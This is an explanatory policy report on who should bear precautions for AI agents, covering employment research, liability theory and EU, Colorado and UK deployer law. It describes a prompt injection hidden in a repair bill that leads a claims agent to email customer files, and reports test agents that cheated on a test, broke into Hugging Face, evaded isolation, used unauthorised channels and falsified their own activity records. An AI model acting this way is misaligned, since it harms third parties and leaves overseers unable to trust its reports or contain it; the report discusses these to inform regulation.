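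However, the share of firms using AI in the paper's calibrated model, 15.2%, is almost exactly at the turning point, so a modest change in the assumptions could put the American economy on the other side. The paper is also still an incomplete draft. The small firms that win customers back in the model are existing firms that adopt AI. Because the number of producers is fixed, the model cannot show whether start-ups built around AI will take business from large companies.

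Even if concentration falls, large firms may not become less profitable. Firooz and colleagues found that, in both periods, markups rose more in industries with more AI hiring.

### What has happened to jobs

2026 studies of AI's effect on employment seem to contradict each other, partly because they define a heavy user differently. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) covers 21,559 American firms that use Ramp, a company that handles business cards and bill payments. Ramp's records show when each firm began to pay for AI and how much it spent, and workforce records from the data company Revelio Labs show how many people it employed.

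Firms that spent heavily on AI employed about 10% more people over the two years after adoption than similar firms that had not yet adopted it. Entry-level employment rose by 12%. Light spenders had no detectable change in employment, so almost all the growth came from heavy spenders.

This evidence that a few firms matter most is weaker than it looks, because the "heavy" adopters are the top third of all adopters in the sample, ranked by AI spending per employee. A third is too many to count as a few firms. As with OpenAI's ranking by tokens per active user, a small firm can also rank above a bank that spends far more in total.

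The direction of causation is also uncertain. Kharazian and colleagues compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that adopted it later, which removes some of the difference between firms that want AI and firms that don't. But a company may buy AI tools in a particular month because it is about to expand.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 senior finance executives around the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Large companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while smaller ones expected modest increases. After weighting the answers to match the American economy, Baslandze and colleagues put the expected loss of employment in 2026 at less than 0.4%.

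Baslandze and colleagues conclude that work may move between companies more than within them. Routine clerical jobs would shrink mostly at large firms, while skilled technical jobs would grow mostly at small ones. If the large firms keep their sales while they cut staff, their labour shares will fall, much as the superstar theory describes. These are forecasts, however, and even the executives' estimates of past productivity gains averaged 1.8% in 2025, well above the 0.4% to 0.8% that they derived from the revenue and employment effects the same executives reported.

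The strongest evidence on cause and effect in large firms comes from Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026). They studied the coding tool GitHub Copilot at 5,414 multinational companies that employ 38% of American programmers. Big companies normally consider new software when a contract comes up for review, and GitHub had scheduled these reviews before Copilot existed. A company with an early review was therefore more likely to adopt Copilot early, whether or not its business was growing.

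A year after the review, reviewed companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical staff each month. Most reviewed companies would have made the same choice about Copilot by then without the review, so the effect on hiring must be larger at those that adopted because of it. Raymond and Dillon estimate that these companies cut quarterly technical hiring by 29%, from about 55 people to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. The companies did not lay off more people, and their total technical headcount did not change in the first year.

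This study and the Ramp study could both be right, since one covers technical hiring at multinationals and the other covers all employment at a wider range of firms. Where they conflict, Raymond and Dillon's study more credibly isolates the effect of AI, because the timing of the reviews was unrelated to a company's plans to grow. Raymond and Dillon also found that early adopters had been hiring more people before Copilot came out, which is a reason for caution about the growth in the Ramp data.

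The reduced hiring does not show how total employment changed. Programmers whom the multinationals did not hire may have found work at smaller companies, or the multinationals may have taken business from competitors, which then cut jobs. The study ends in June 2025, when Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions, so it provides little evidence about agents that carry out whole tasks.

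*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) measures companies' exposure to agents specifically. It uses records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models, and counts the tokens in exchanges that ended with the model calling a tool. A company counts as highly exposed if its share price tended to move strongly with changes in how fast this agent activity grew, after allowing for movements in the whole stock market.

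Exposure that was one standard deviation higher predicted 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a more capable coding agent, in September 2025, the six-month difference was 4.7%. Junior jobs accounted for most of the difference. Borri and colleagues' estimates were negative in all five broad industry groups they examined, and largest in health.

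A regulator could not use this measure to identify large deployers, because it reflects what investors think rather than whether a company uses agents. Shares in a translation agency might react strongly to agent activity because investors expect agents to replace its services. The agency would count as exposed, and might stop hiring, even if it had never used an agent. Borri and colleagues did find that more exposed companies were later more likely to mention AI agents in official filings, but only by 1.4 percentage points.

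### How much of the total effect comes from the top firms?

A few firms could play a large role in AI's economic effects, even though some of this evidence suggests that the effects are spread widely. The effects appear in many industries, but each industry could have its own superstar firms. The expected effect on total employment is small, but that total could include large gains and losses that offset each other.

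Research on the whole economy doesn't settle the question either. *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) used records covering almost every American employer and found that output was 7% higher where exposure to AI was one standard deviation higher. Employment rose by 4% where AI probably needs a human to work with it, and did not change significantly where AI can work alone. But the study compared industries and states, so its results don't separate large firms from small ones.

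Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, come closer to adding up the effects on individual firms. They estimate that among 2,600 listed American companies between 2011 and 2021, AI raised productivity by 8.87% at adopters and lowered it by 0.7% at the others. Together these estimates imply a rise of 0.61% in aggregate productivity. Counting only the adopters' gains would overstate the total. However, the study doesn't separate out the largest adopters, and it leaves out financial companies, which are among the most eager users of AI.

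None of these designs measures the share of AI's total effect that passes through the top firms. A study that did would have to combine several of them. Researchers would need data on each company's use of agents from all its suppliers, and would match it to tax and payroll records for all employers, including small private ones. They would rank the companies by use before measuring effects. Otherwise, firms that grew because of AI would move into the top group and make its share look larger.

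The researchers would then need a reason, unrelated to firms' prospects, why some adopted earlier than others. The GitHub contract reviews provided such a reason, but this one would have to apply to small companies as well as large ones. The researchers would estimate the effect separately for the top firms, for other adopters and for firms without agents, which might lose customers to the adopters. They would then multiply each group's effect by its share of the economy. The figures in this table are invented.

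| Group | Share of output | Effect of agents on the group's output | Contribution to total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 heaviest users | 20% | +3% | +0.6% |
| Other adopters | 30% | +2% | +0.6% |
| Firms without agents | 50% | −0.4% | −0.2% |
| All firms | 100% | | +1.0% |

The top 50 firms account for 60% of the total effect in this example. Ignoring the losses at firms without agents would have put the top 50's share at 50%.

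For jobs, a single percentage could be meaningless. Suppose large firms cut 500,000 jobs because of agents and small firms added 400,000. The net loss would be 100,000 jobs, and the large firms' "share" of it would be 500%. Reporting the losses and gains separately would be better.

### Economic weight and safety risk

Even a perfect version of this study would leave a gap in the argument for overseeing agents through large deployers. It would show where agents raise output or change employment, but they may be dangerous elsewhere. The 50 firms in the table might owe most of their gains to agents that forecast demand or draft contracts for lawyers to check, and mistakes in that work would mostly cost the firms their own money.

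A software company with 20 employees might maintain a free component that thousands of other businesses use. If its coding agent introduced a security flaw, all of those businesses could be at risk, even though the company would account for a tiny share of sales and employment. Similarly, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a test that had almost no effect on GDP.

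## Which harms can a deployer prevent, and which can only a developer prevent?

The company whose agent causes a harm is not always the one that could have prevented it most cheaply. An insurer can reduce how much its claims agent overpays by lowering the agent's payment limit, but no customer of OpenAI could have kept OpenAI's test agents out of Hugging Face. For many other harms, several companies could each prevent part of the damage. Legal scholars have studied this problem in car accidents and corporate fraud, and their work helps show when a regulator should turn to deployers and when to developers.

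### Cheap precautions, gatekeepers and deep pockets

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". If that party has to pay for accidents, it will take every precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents.

With AI agents, the cheapest cost avoider can depend on how many companies have the same problem. Suppose an agent misreads some repair bills, and each insurer can add its own check for $20,000, while the developer can fix the model for $2 million. Ten insurers would spend $200,000 on checks, so fixing the model would be wasteful, but 500 insurers would spend $10 million. If both remedies work equally well, it is cheaper for the developer to fix the model once the fault affects more than 100 insurers ($2 million ÷ $20,000).

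Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) is about people who can stop someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who will not approve false accounts. Kraakman sets four conditions for making a gatekeeper liable:

- Penalties on the wrongdoers themselves do not deter enough serious misconduct.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene.
- The gatekeeper can reliably prevent the misconduct, even if the wrongdoer looks for a more obliging one.
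- Legal rules can lead the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

A large deployer controls whether a developer's model gets access to its customers and its bank account, but it is not quite a gatekeeper in this sense, because it also runs the agent and profits from the agent's work. Kraakman's condition about the gatekeeper's own reasons still helps show where a rule would add something. An insurer already loses money when its agent overpays, so a rule against overpayment would add little. The insurer has much less reason to look for honest customers whose claims the agent wrongly refuses.

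Company size matters because nobody can pay more in damages than they own. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that a party with few assets has too little reason to prevent a large harm. Suppose a precaution that costs $50,000 a year lowers the annual chance of a $10 million loss to customers from 2% to 1%. It prevents an average of $100,000 of harm a year, so it is worth taking. A company with $50 million would take it, because it would have to pay for the whole loss. A company with $1 million can lose only that $1 million, so the precaution would save it an average of only $10,000 a year, and it would be better off financially taking the risk.

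This is a good reason to make large deployers pay for the harm they cause, but a weaker reason to inspect them. If the threat of damages already makes a large insurer careful, a regulator may be more useful at a small company, which the threat does not deter.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) applies economic reasoning to developers and deployers and concludes that agents call for adjustments to ordinary liability law, not a new system. He also distinguishes victims by how much control they have over the risk. A driver who chooses a self-driving car has some control, while a hospital patient may not even know that the hospital is using AI. Such a patient cannot take precautions, so the hospital or the developer has to.

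### The case for regulating use

A deployer knows what its agent is for and decides what the agent may do. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects organisations to keep control of an agent's permitted actions and its access to information for the foreseeable future, according to JD Supra's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*. These controls can work even when nobody understands the error. The insurer's $5,000 limit restricts an overpayment whether a fault in the model or a badly written instruction caused it.

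In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for focusing on how AI is used. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy slowly because organisations had to rearrange their work around them. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. They believe this gives individuals, organisations and policymakers several places to intervene, according to 4o4-ai's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

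One example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails to trick people into giving away passwords or money. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a sales campaign from a fraud, but an email provider can examine the sender and the links. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore place the main defences against misuse outside the model.

*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly recommends that regulation target use cases and their impact. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports the criticism that constraining models can block productive uses while doing little to prevent harm, and finds many of the critics' points compelling. For example, an insurer would have little use for a model that refused to discuss how thieves break into cars.

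A deployer cannot see inside the model, so it may not know what it is guarding against. Supporters of regulating use can reply that a deployer can test the agent instead and set limits based on the results. An insurer, for example, can run the agent on thousands of old claims and compare its decisions with those its staff made. This works well for ordinary mistakes, but old claims would reveal little about how the agent responds to a new kind of attack.

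*AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a more basic objection, that gradual early effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies or that people can control it without technical breakthroughs. The essay accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be correct for other reasons. But if controlling agents requires breakthroughs, a developer is much more likely to make them than an insurer.

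### The case for regulating developers

A regulator can get to know the leading developers quite easily because there are so few of them. When the ICO began a programme to supervise developers of foundation models (general models that other companies adapt) in 2025, it chose 11 companies. According to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), the ICO selected them by their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. By October 2026, ten had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to. The ICO had paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into its chatbot, Grok.

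DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) points out that changes at ten companies can affect a very large number of customers, because a relatively small number of foundation models power many AI tools. But the companies have so far only promised some of these changes, and the ICO acknowledges that current training methods make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law.

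Developers can also fix a fault once for all their customers, and they know how they trained and tested the model. Regulating developers can spare their customers some trouble. Caputo (2025) explains that governments could track the computing resources used in training, use them to roughly predict what a new model could do, and place the burden on the large companies best able to bear it. This approach assumes that developers improve models mainly by making the initial training larger. Caputo saw growing evidence in early 2025 that this was changing, which would make training resources a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

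Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) argues that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Such a law might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development. It could cover how the company protects its secrets, tests its models and uses them internally, even if a new model needed less computing power than the last.

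The same reasoning partly supports regulating large deployers. How an insurer grants permissions and investigates mistakes affects all of its agents, so a regulator could learn more from studying the company than from studying one agent. But an insurer that does both well would still lack the developer's knowledge of the model.

Supporters of laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, also argue that voluntary promises have failed. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its own safety commitments in the past two years, and no outside standard prevented this. ARI (2026) counts three US states with laws on developers' safety frameworks, which describe how developers manage serious risks, but says that no existing law requires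 the safety practices to be adequate.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended more disclosure by developers, outside testing, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. A customer could ask for some of this in a contract, but only a few customers are important enough to a developer to insist on it.

Critics object that a developer cannot know every setting in which its customers will use a model. This is a good reason not to make OpenAI decide whether a particular driver's insurance covers a windscreen, but a much weaker reason not to make it fix known faults and warn its customers about them.

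### Who could have stopped each harm?

The table compares eight kinds of harm.

| Harm | What a deployer could do | What a developer could do | Who is better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong payment | Lower the limit, check the policy, send doubtful claims to staff | Improve how the model reads bills | Deployer |
| A leak of customer data | Restrict the agent's access to records and outside addresses | Make the model better at resisting hidden instructions | Both, though the deployer can limit the damage more reliably |
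| A discriminatory decision | Compare results for different groups of customers | Test the model for common biases | Deployer, unless the same bias appears at many companies |
| A flaw in every copy of a model | Work around it or switch the agent off | Repair the model and warn customers | Developer |
| Misuse by criminals | Check identities and documents | Refuse requests and close accounts | Developer, if criminals have no good alternative |
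| Harm from a developer's internal deployment | Nothing | Isolate tests, restrict access and monitor the agents | Developer |
| Harm from an open-weight model | Control its own copy | Test the model before publishing it | Developer before publication; afterwards, whoever runs each copy |
| Many firms failing together | Keep staff or another model ready | Introduce updates gradually and keep old versions available | Neither alone |

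The wrong payment is the easiest case. Even a perfect model would overpay if the insurer gave it last year's price list, and only the insurer knows which list is current.

A leak of customer data is harder to assign to either the deployer or the developer. Suppose a fraudster sends the insurer a repair bill and hides an instruction in it, in white text on a white background, to email the last 50 customer files to an outside address. The agent treats the instruction as the insurer's and sends the files. This attack is called a prompt injection. Developers can train models to resist it, but an attacker can keep trying new wording.

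The programmer Simon Willison warned in 2025 that attackers can steal data through agents that combine access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. The claims agent needs all three to do its job, but the insurer could allow it to write only to addresses already on file. The agent then couldn't send data to a new address supplied by the fraudster, even if the model obeyed the fraudster's message.

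Discrimination is harder to notice than a theft or an overpayment, because each decision may look reasonable on its own. Suppose the agent sends 3% of claims from one district to fraud investigators and 6% from another. The insurer can check whether the second district has more fraud, while the developer may not know where the customers live. But the insurer loses little money by investigating honest people, so it has less reason to check for discrimination than for overpayments, and a regulator could help more.

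If the cause is in the model, however, the developer would be better placed to correct the bias. A model that treats certain ways of writing as a sign of dishonesty could put the same people at a disadvantage at every insurer that uses it, and each insurer would see only its own figures. The developer might need the insurers' results to discover the bias.

Whether developers can prevent misuse by criminals depends largely on Kraakman's condition that a gatekeeper must be effective even when the wrongdoer can go elsewhere. Many models can write a phishing email, so a criminal turned away by one developer can use another developer's model. If only two or three models can find serious flaws in a power company's software, refusal by their developers is much more effective. This helps to explain why Narayanan and Kapoor put their defences outside the model while supporters of frontier laws concentrate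 on developers, since those laws are mainly meant for rare and dangerous abilities rather than ordinary ones like phishing.

Criminals target large deployers more often than they get AI from them. An insurer, for example, can defend itself against forged photographs, but it can't stop a gang from using its own AI account to attack someone else.

### Harm before any customer is involved

Some harm arises while a developer is still testing a model. In OpenAI's test in July 2026, 700 of about 1,200 agents went on to take part in the attack on Hugging Face. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* adds that the agents got round measures meant to isolate them from each other, and that some falsified the records of their own activity. OpenAI said it did not intend to release the model mainly responsible. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that some of its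 Claude models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Muvija M reported for Reuters.

On 8 October 2026, the ICO confirmed that it had made enquiries about recent testing and deployment of agents. It had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. According to DIGIT, agents in some reported cases had bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. The ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy does not excuse poor compliance. The enquiries are not a finding that anyone broke the law. The ICO's responsibilities mainly concern personal data, so its powers may not cover a break-in that exposes no personal data.

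On the same day, the ICO asked both developers and deployers for evidence on how they manage agents. The request covers six themes, including security, accountability and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). It creates no new duties, but the answers will inform a statutory code that the ICO considers when enforcing the law.

The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* describes data protection law as a minimum standard for both developers and deployers. In an earlier consultation, the *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, the ICO asked how to divide accountability among the companies in the supply chain.

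In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use the most advanced future systems internally first. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published their report, adds that some systems may never be released, in which case customers would have no chance to test or refuse to buy them.

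*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, like Kwon and Casper, say developers have often not put internal safeguards in place. Laws on developers may not make up for this. LawAI shares Pistillo's doubt about whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. EU law had a clearer basis to apply to the Hugging Face attack because a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, but the Act might not have covered an attack by internal models alone.

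California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, has a different gap. It requires incident reports only for models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and OpenAI has not published enough information to show whether its internal model did. LawAI recommends applying the reporting duty to the developer instead, so that it covers all of the company's foundation models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would also cover them all.

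Supporters of regulating use could reasonably argue, applying Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, that this harm came from deployment because OpenAI was using the agents. But a rule for large deployers would then have to cover tests as well as ordinary business, and the regulator would need enough expertise to judge a model that nobody outside the company had used. In practice, this would amount to regulating developers.

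### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. They don't need an account with the developer, so the developer cannot stop a criminal by closing one. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

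A developer's best chance to prevent harm is therefore before publication. Regulators can sometimes influence developers at that stage. The ten developers that made or promised changes for the ICO included DeepSeek, Meta and Stability AI, which have all published open-weight models. But a regulator that discovered a dangerous ability after publication could not recall the copies.

A large company that runs an open-weight model itself gains some control over it. The insurer could keep the same version for years, record everything it did and move it to computers with no internet connection. The insurer would also take on work that a developer or cloud company normally does, such as installing corrections and watching for attacks. Supervising large deployers could therefore be more useful for open-weight models than for others, but a size threshold would exclude small deployers, such as a criminal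 running a copy at home.

How much this gap matters depends on what the model adds to what is already available. A speaker in CSIS's *Surveying the Future of U.S. Open Foundation Model Policy* suggests comparing the risks of open weights with those from closed models and from information already on the internet. If a fraudster can get the same phishing email from a dozen other models, withholding one more makes little difference. The speaker also notes that openness comes in degrees. A developer might, for instance, give the weights to vetted researchers before deciding whether to publish them.

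Once a dangerous ability is widely available, no developer can stop the harm. Only the likely victims and the companies that serve them, such as email providers, banks and software suppliers, can still defend against it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore more persuasive here than for an unreleased model.

### When many firms use the same model

Large firms that each manage their agents carefully can still fail at the same time. Suppose ten insurers each have a 1% chance each year of an agent failure serious enough to stop them from paying claims. The table compares failures with separate causes to failures that always come from a model all ten share.

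| | Separate causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular insurer fails | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that at least one insurer fails | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten fail | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

Both cases average one failure every ten years. If the failures had separate causes, the other insurers could probably take on some of the work, and drivers could rent a car or find a repairer without too much delay. If all ten failed at once, repairers across the country might go unpaid.

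Each insurer still has a 1% chance of failure and may not know which models its competitors use. It could keep a second model ready, but it would be paying for a precaution that mostly benefits other people. If all ten insurers chose the same second model, they could also overload it by all switching to it on the same day.

The developer could release each update to a small share of customers first, so that a fault would stop one insurer instead of ten. It could also let customers return to the previous version. Some large deployers might demand this in their contracts, though even JPMorgan, the largest American bank, says it depends on its vendors. Neither precaution would help if the fault had been in the model from the start.

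One advantage of regulating large deployers is that the regulator could ask each insurer which models it relied on and learn that eight of the ten used the same one. No insurer could find that out alone. The regulator could then ask some of them to prepare to work without that model, but it would still need the developer to repair it.

### Where the two approaches really disagree

Few supporters of regulating developers want OpenAI to set an insurer's payment limit, and OpenAI's customers cannot supervise its internal tests. The disagreement is mainly about leaks, biased decisions, shared flaws and criminal misuse, because both the developer and others can do something about them. Often the developer can make these harms rarer and the deployer can limit the damage when they happen.

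Suppose prompt injections cause 100 leaks a year at companies that use the same model, at an average cost of $10,000 each, or $1 million in total. The developer could halve the number of leaks for $300,000 a year. The deployers could halve the cost of each leak by spending the same amount between them. Either precaution alone would save $500,000 a year. But once one was in place, adding the other would save only $250,000, which is less than the $300,000 it would cost.

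In this case only one of the precautions is worth taking, and each side would prefer the other to pay. A regulator would have to choose, and supporters of the two approaches would choose differently. The disagreement matters less when the harm is more serious. If each leak cost $20,000, the second precaution would save $500,000, and it would be worth requiring both.

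## What must a company that deploys agents do under current law?

Several laws already divide responsibility for precautions between developers and deployers, and the EU's AI Act does so in the most detail. Most of the Act's duties for deployers depend on what an AI system is for, not on how independently it acts or how large the company using it is.

### Deployer duties in the EU

The main duties apply to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some of these are products, or safety parts of products, that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The others have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The newsletter writer Andres Lehtmets summarises the list as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes.

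Suppose the insurer in the earlier example also sells health insurance, and uses a second agent to set each applicant's premium. This use is on the list. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the insurer would have to:

- use the agent in line with the provider's instructions;
- assign people to oversee it who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any data it feeds the agent is relevant and sufficiently representative;
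- monitor the agent, and suspend it if there is reason to think that it poses a risk even when used as instructed;
- keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them.

An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system on them at work. Deployers have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

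The insurer's duties depend heavily on the provider's instructions. Article 26 lets the insurer decide how to organise its staff to carry out the oversight measures the provider specifies. It does not set the number of overseers or the share of decisions they should check. If the provider did not foresee how the insurer would use the agent, following the instructions might achieve little.

The logging duty is also limited. The insurer has to keep only the logs under its control, which may exclude records on the software company's servers. Article 26 does not require anyone to read the logs, although it would be hard to monitor the agent without them. Six months of logs would hold roughly 36 million entries if the pricing agent took as many actions as the claims agent, about 200,000 a day.

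A financial company that must follow internal governance rules under EU financial law meets the AI Act's duty to monitor the AI system by complying with those rules. The Act therefore adds less than the list suggests for many banks and insurers, which are likely to be among the largest deployers.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the system's impact on people's fundamental rights. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do this for most of the listed uses. So must any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. Before first use, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups could suffer harm, who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must then notify the authority that enforces the Act.

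A company's size does not affect whether it must do this assessment. A private retailer with 300,000 employees could use an agent to reject job applicants without an assessment, but a lender with 30 employees would need one to use an agent to score its borrowers.

### When a deployer takes on a provider's duties

A deployer that becomes a provider under Article 25 has many more duties. It must make sure that the system meets all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended Act. Those requirements include managing risks throughout the system's life, preparing technical documents and designing the system so that people can oversee it. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements, before anyone uses it.

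A company can become a provider by making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. The AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

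This definition could matter for agents because a deployer can change what an agent does without changing its code. Suppose the pricing agent originally recommended premiums for staff to approve, and the insurer then changes a setting to let it send quotes straight to applicants. If the provider had assessed the agent only for making recommendations, this change could weaken the human oversight on which the agent's compliance depended. The insurer would then arguably have become the provider.

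A company that builds its own agent can become a provider without modifying an existing system. The Act defines a provider to include an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, and "putting into service" includes supplying it for the organisation's own use. A bank that builds a credit-scoring agent for its own loan officers therefore has the duties of both a provider and a deployer, even if it never sells the agent. The rule does not mention company size, but it probably applies more often to large companies.

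Even an American company with no office in the EU counts as a deployer under the Act if people in the EU use its AI system's output.

### Is the claims agent high-risk?

The claims agent can pay up to $50 million a day without human approval, but is probably not high-risk under the AI Act. The only insurance entry in Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. A claim for a cracked windscreen falls under car insurance, and paying it does not involve pricing.

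Even a health insurer's claims agent would probably fall outside the list. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation. According to the law firm William Fry, a system used solely for a separate function such as claims management is not high-risk under the draft. The table applies the list to several agents the insurer might use.

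| The agent's job | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay car insurance claims | No | Car insurance is not on the list |
| Pay health insurance claims and do nothing else | No, under the draft guidelines | Managing claims is separate from pricing |
| Set premiums for car insurance | No | The entry covers only life and health insurance |
| Set premiums for health insurance | Yes | The list names this use |
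| Set health premiums and look for fraud | Yes | Adding fraud detection does not remove the pricing use |
| Give difficult claims to staff according to their past performance | Probably | The employment entry covers allocating work by individual behaviour |

The last row shows how a small addition could bring the claims agent within the list. If the insurer told the agent to send every claim above $5,000 to the employee who had settled similar claims fastest, the agent would be high-risk because of its effect on the insurer's own staff. Its decisions about drivers would remain outside the list.

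General office agents are harder to classify, because customers can use them for almost anything. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the draft classifies a system mainly by the purpose its provider states in instructions, technical documents and advertising. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. Forbidding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's examples promote them. So a company that advertises its general agent as a tool for hiring could not easily avoid a provider's duties.

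Some duties do cover the claims agent. EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and it generally gives that person a right to human intervention. Refusing a large claim could well qualify, but promptly paying a small one probably would not. The AI Act also requires the agent's maker to design it so that drivers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

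### The delay to December 2027

Even for the listed uses, most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU had planned to apply them from 2 August 2026, but a few days before that date it postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation gives two main reasons. The technical standards that would help companies comply were late, and so were the national bodies that were supposed to check compliance.

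Annex III uses now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and high-risk products until 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems on the EU market before the Annex III date will come under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them.

The exemption for existing systems could matter more than the delay. If the health insurer's pricing agent were on the market by November 2027, it might stay outside the rules for years. But the software company might replace the agent's underlying model every few months, and one of these changes could count as a substantial modification and end the exemption. Until regulators or courts decide how much an agent can change and still count as the same system, neither company will know how long the exemption lasts.

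The amendment also weakened one of the few duties that apply to every business deployer, whatever its AI system is for. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, but now they must take measures to help them develop that understanding. The law firm Steptoe points out that the amendment did not suspend the Act's existing bans on certain practices or generally postpone the transparency duties that take effect on 2 August 2026.

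### Colorado's two laws

Colorado went further than the EU by withdrawing its main duties for deployers before they took effect. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, healthcare and similar matters. It would have required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems, run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year.

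The 2024 law would have exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the programme and the assessments, provided they did not train the system on their own data. It would have treated insurers as compliant if they were subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurers' use of data and algorithms.

The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect in January 2027. It drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. Companies will instead have to give people notice that they use automated systems in these decisions, explain unfavourable results and provide human review.

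The two laws would expose different problems. If an agent sends claims from one district to fraud investigators twice as often as claims from another, a company doing an annual assessment would have reason to compare the districts. A driver who receives an explanation learns only about their own claim, not that their neighbours have had the same trouble. Human review might correct the decision for that driver, but it would not help anyone who did not ask for a review.

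The newer approach, notice and review, costs companies less than impact assessments. It also helps people whom an assessment might miss, since an agent that treats all districts equally can still misread one person's medical bill. But it relies on individuals to discover faults, while impact assessments give that work to the company, which has the data for all its customers.

### Guidance in Britain and Singapore

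Britain has no general AI law comparable to the EU's, so its regulators apply existing law to agents. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has given the most direct guidance. According to the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a company is as responsible for what an agent does as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A company that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

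One of the CMA's examples is an agent that processes refunds, which closely resembles the claims agent. The company should design it to respect customers' legal rights and any extra rights in their contracts. An experienced person should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. If the agent repeatedly fails to apply the extra time the shop allows for returns, for example, the company should quickly correct its instructions.

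The CMA also wants a human "actively checking" that the agent makes correct decisions. For an agent that settles 10,000 claims a day, this can hardly mean checking every decision, and the CMA's examples involve regular review. Checking a well-chosen sample would probably meet the expectation, but the guidance does not give a sample size.

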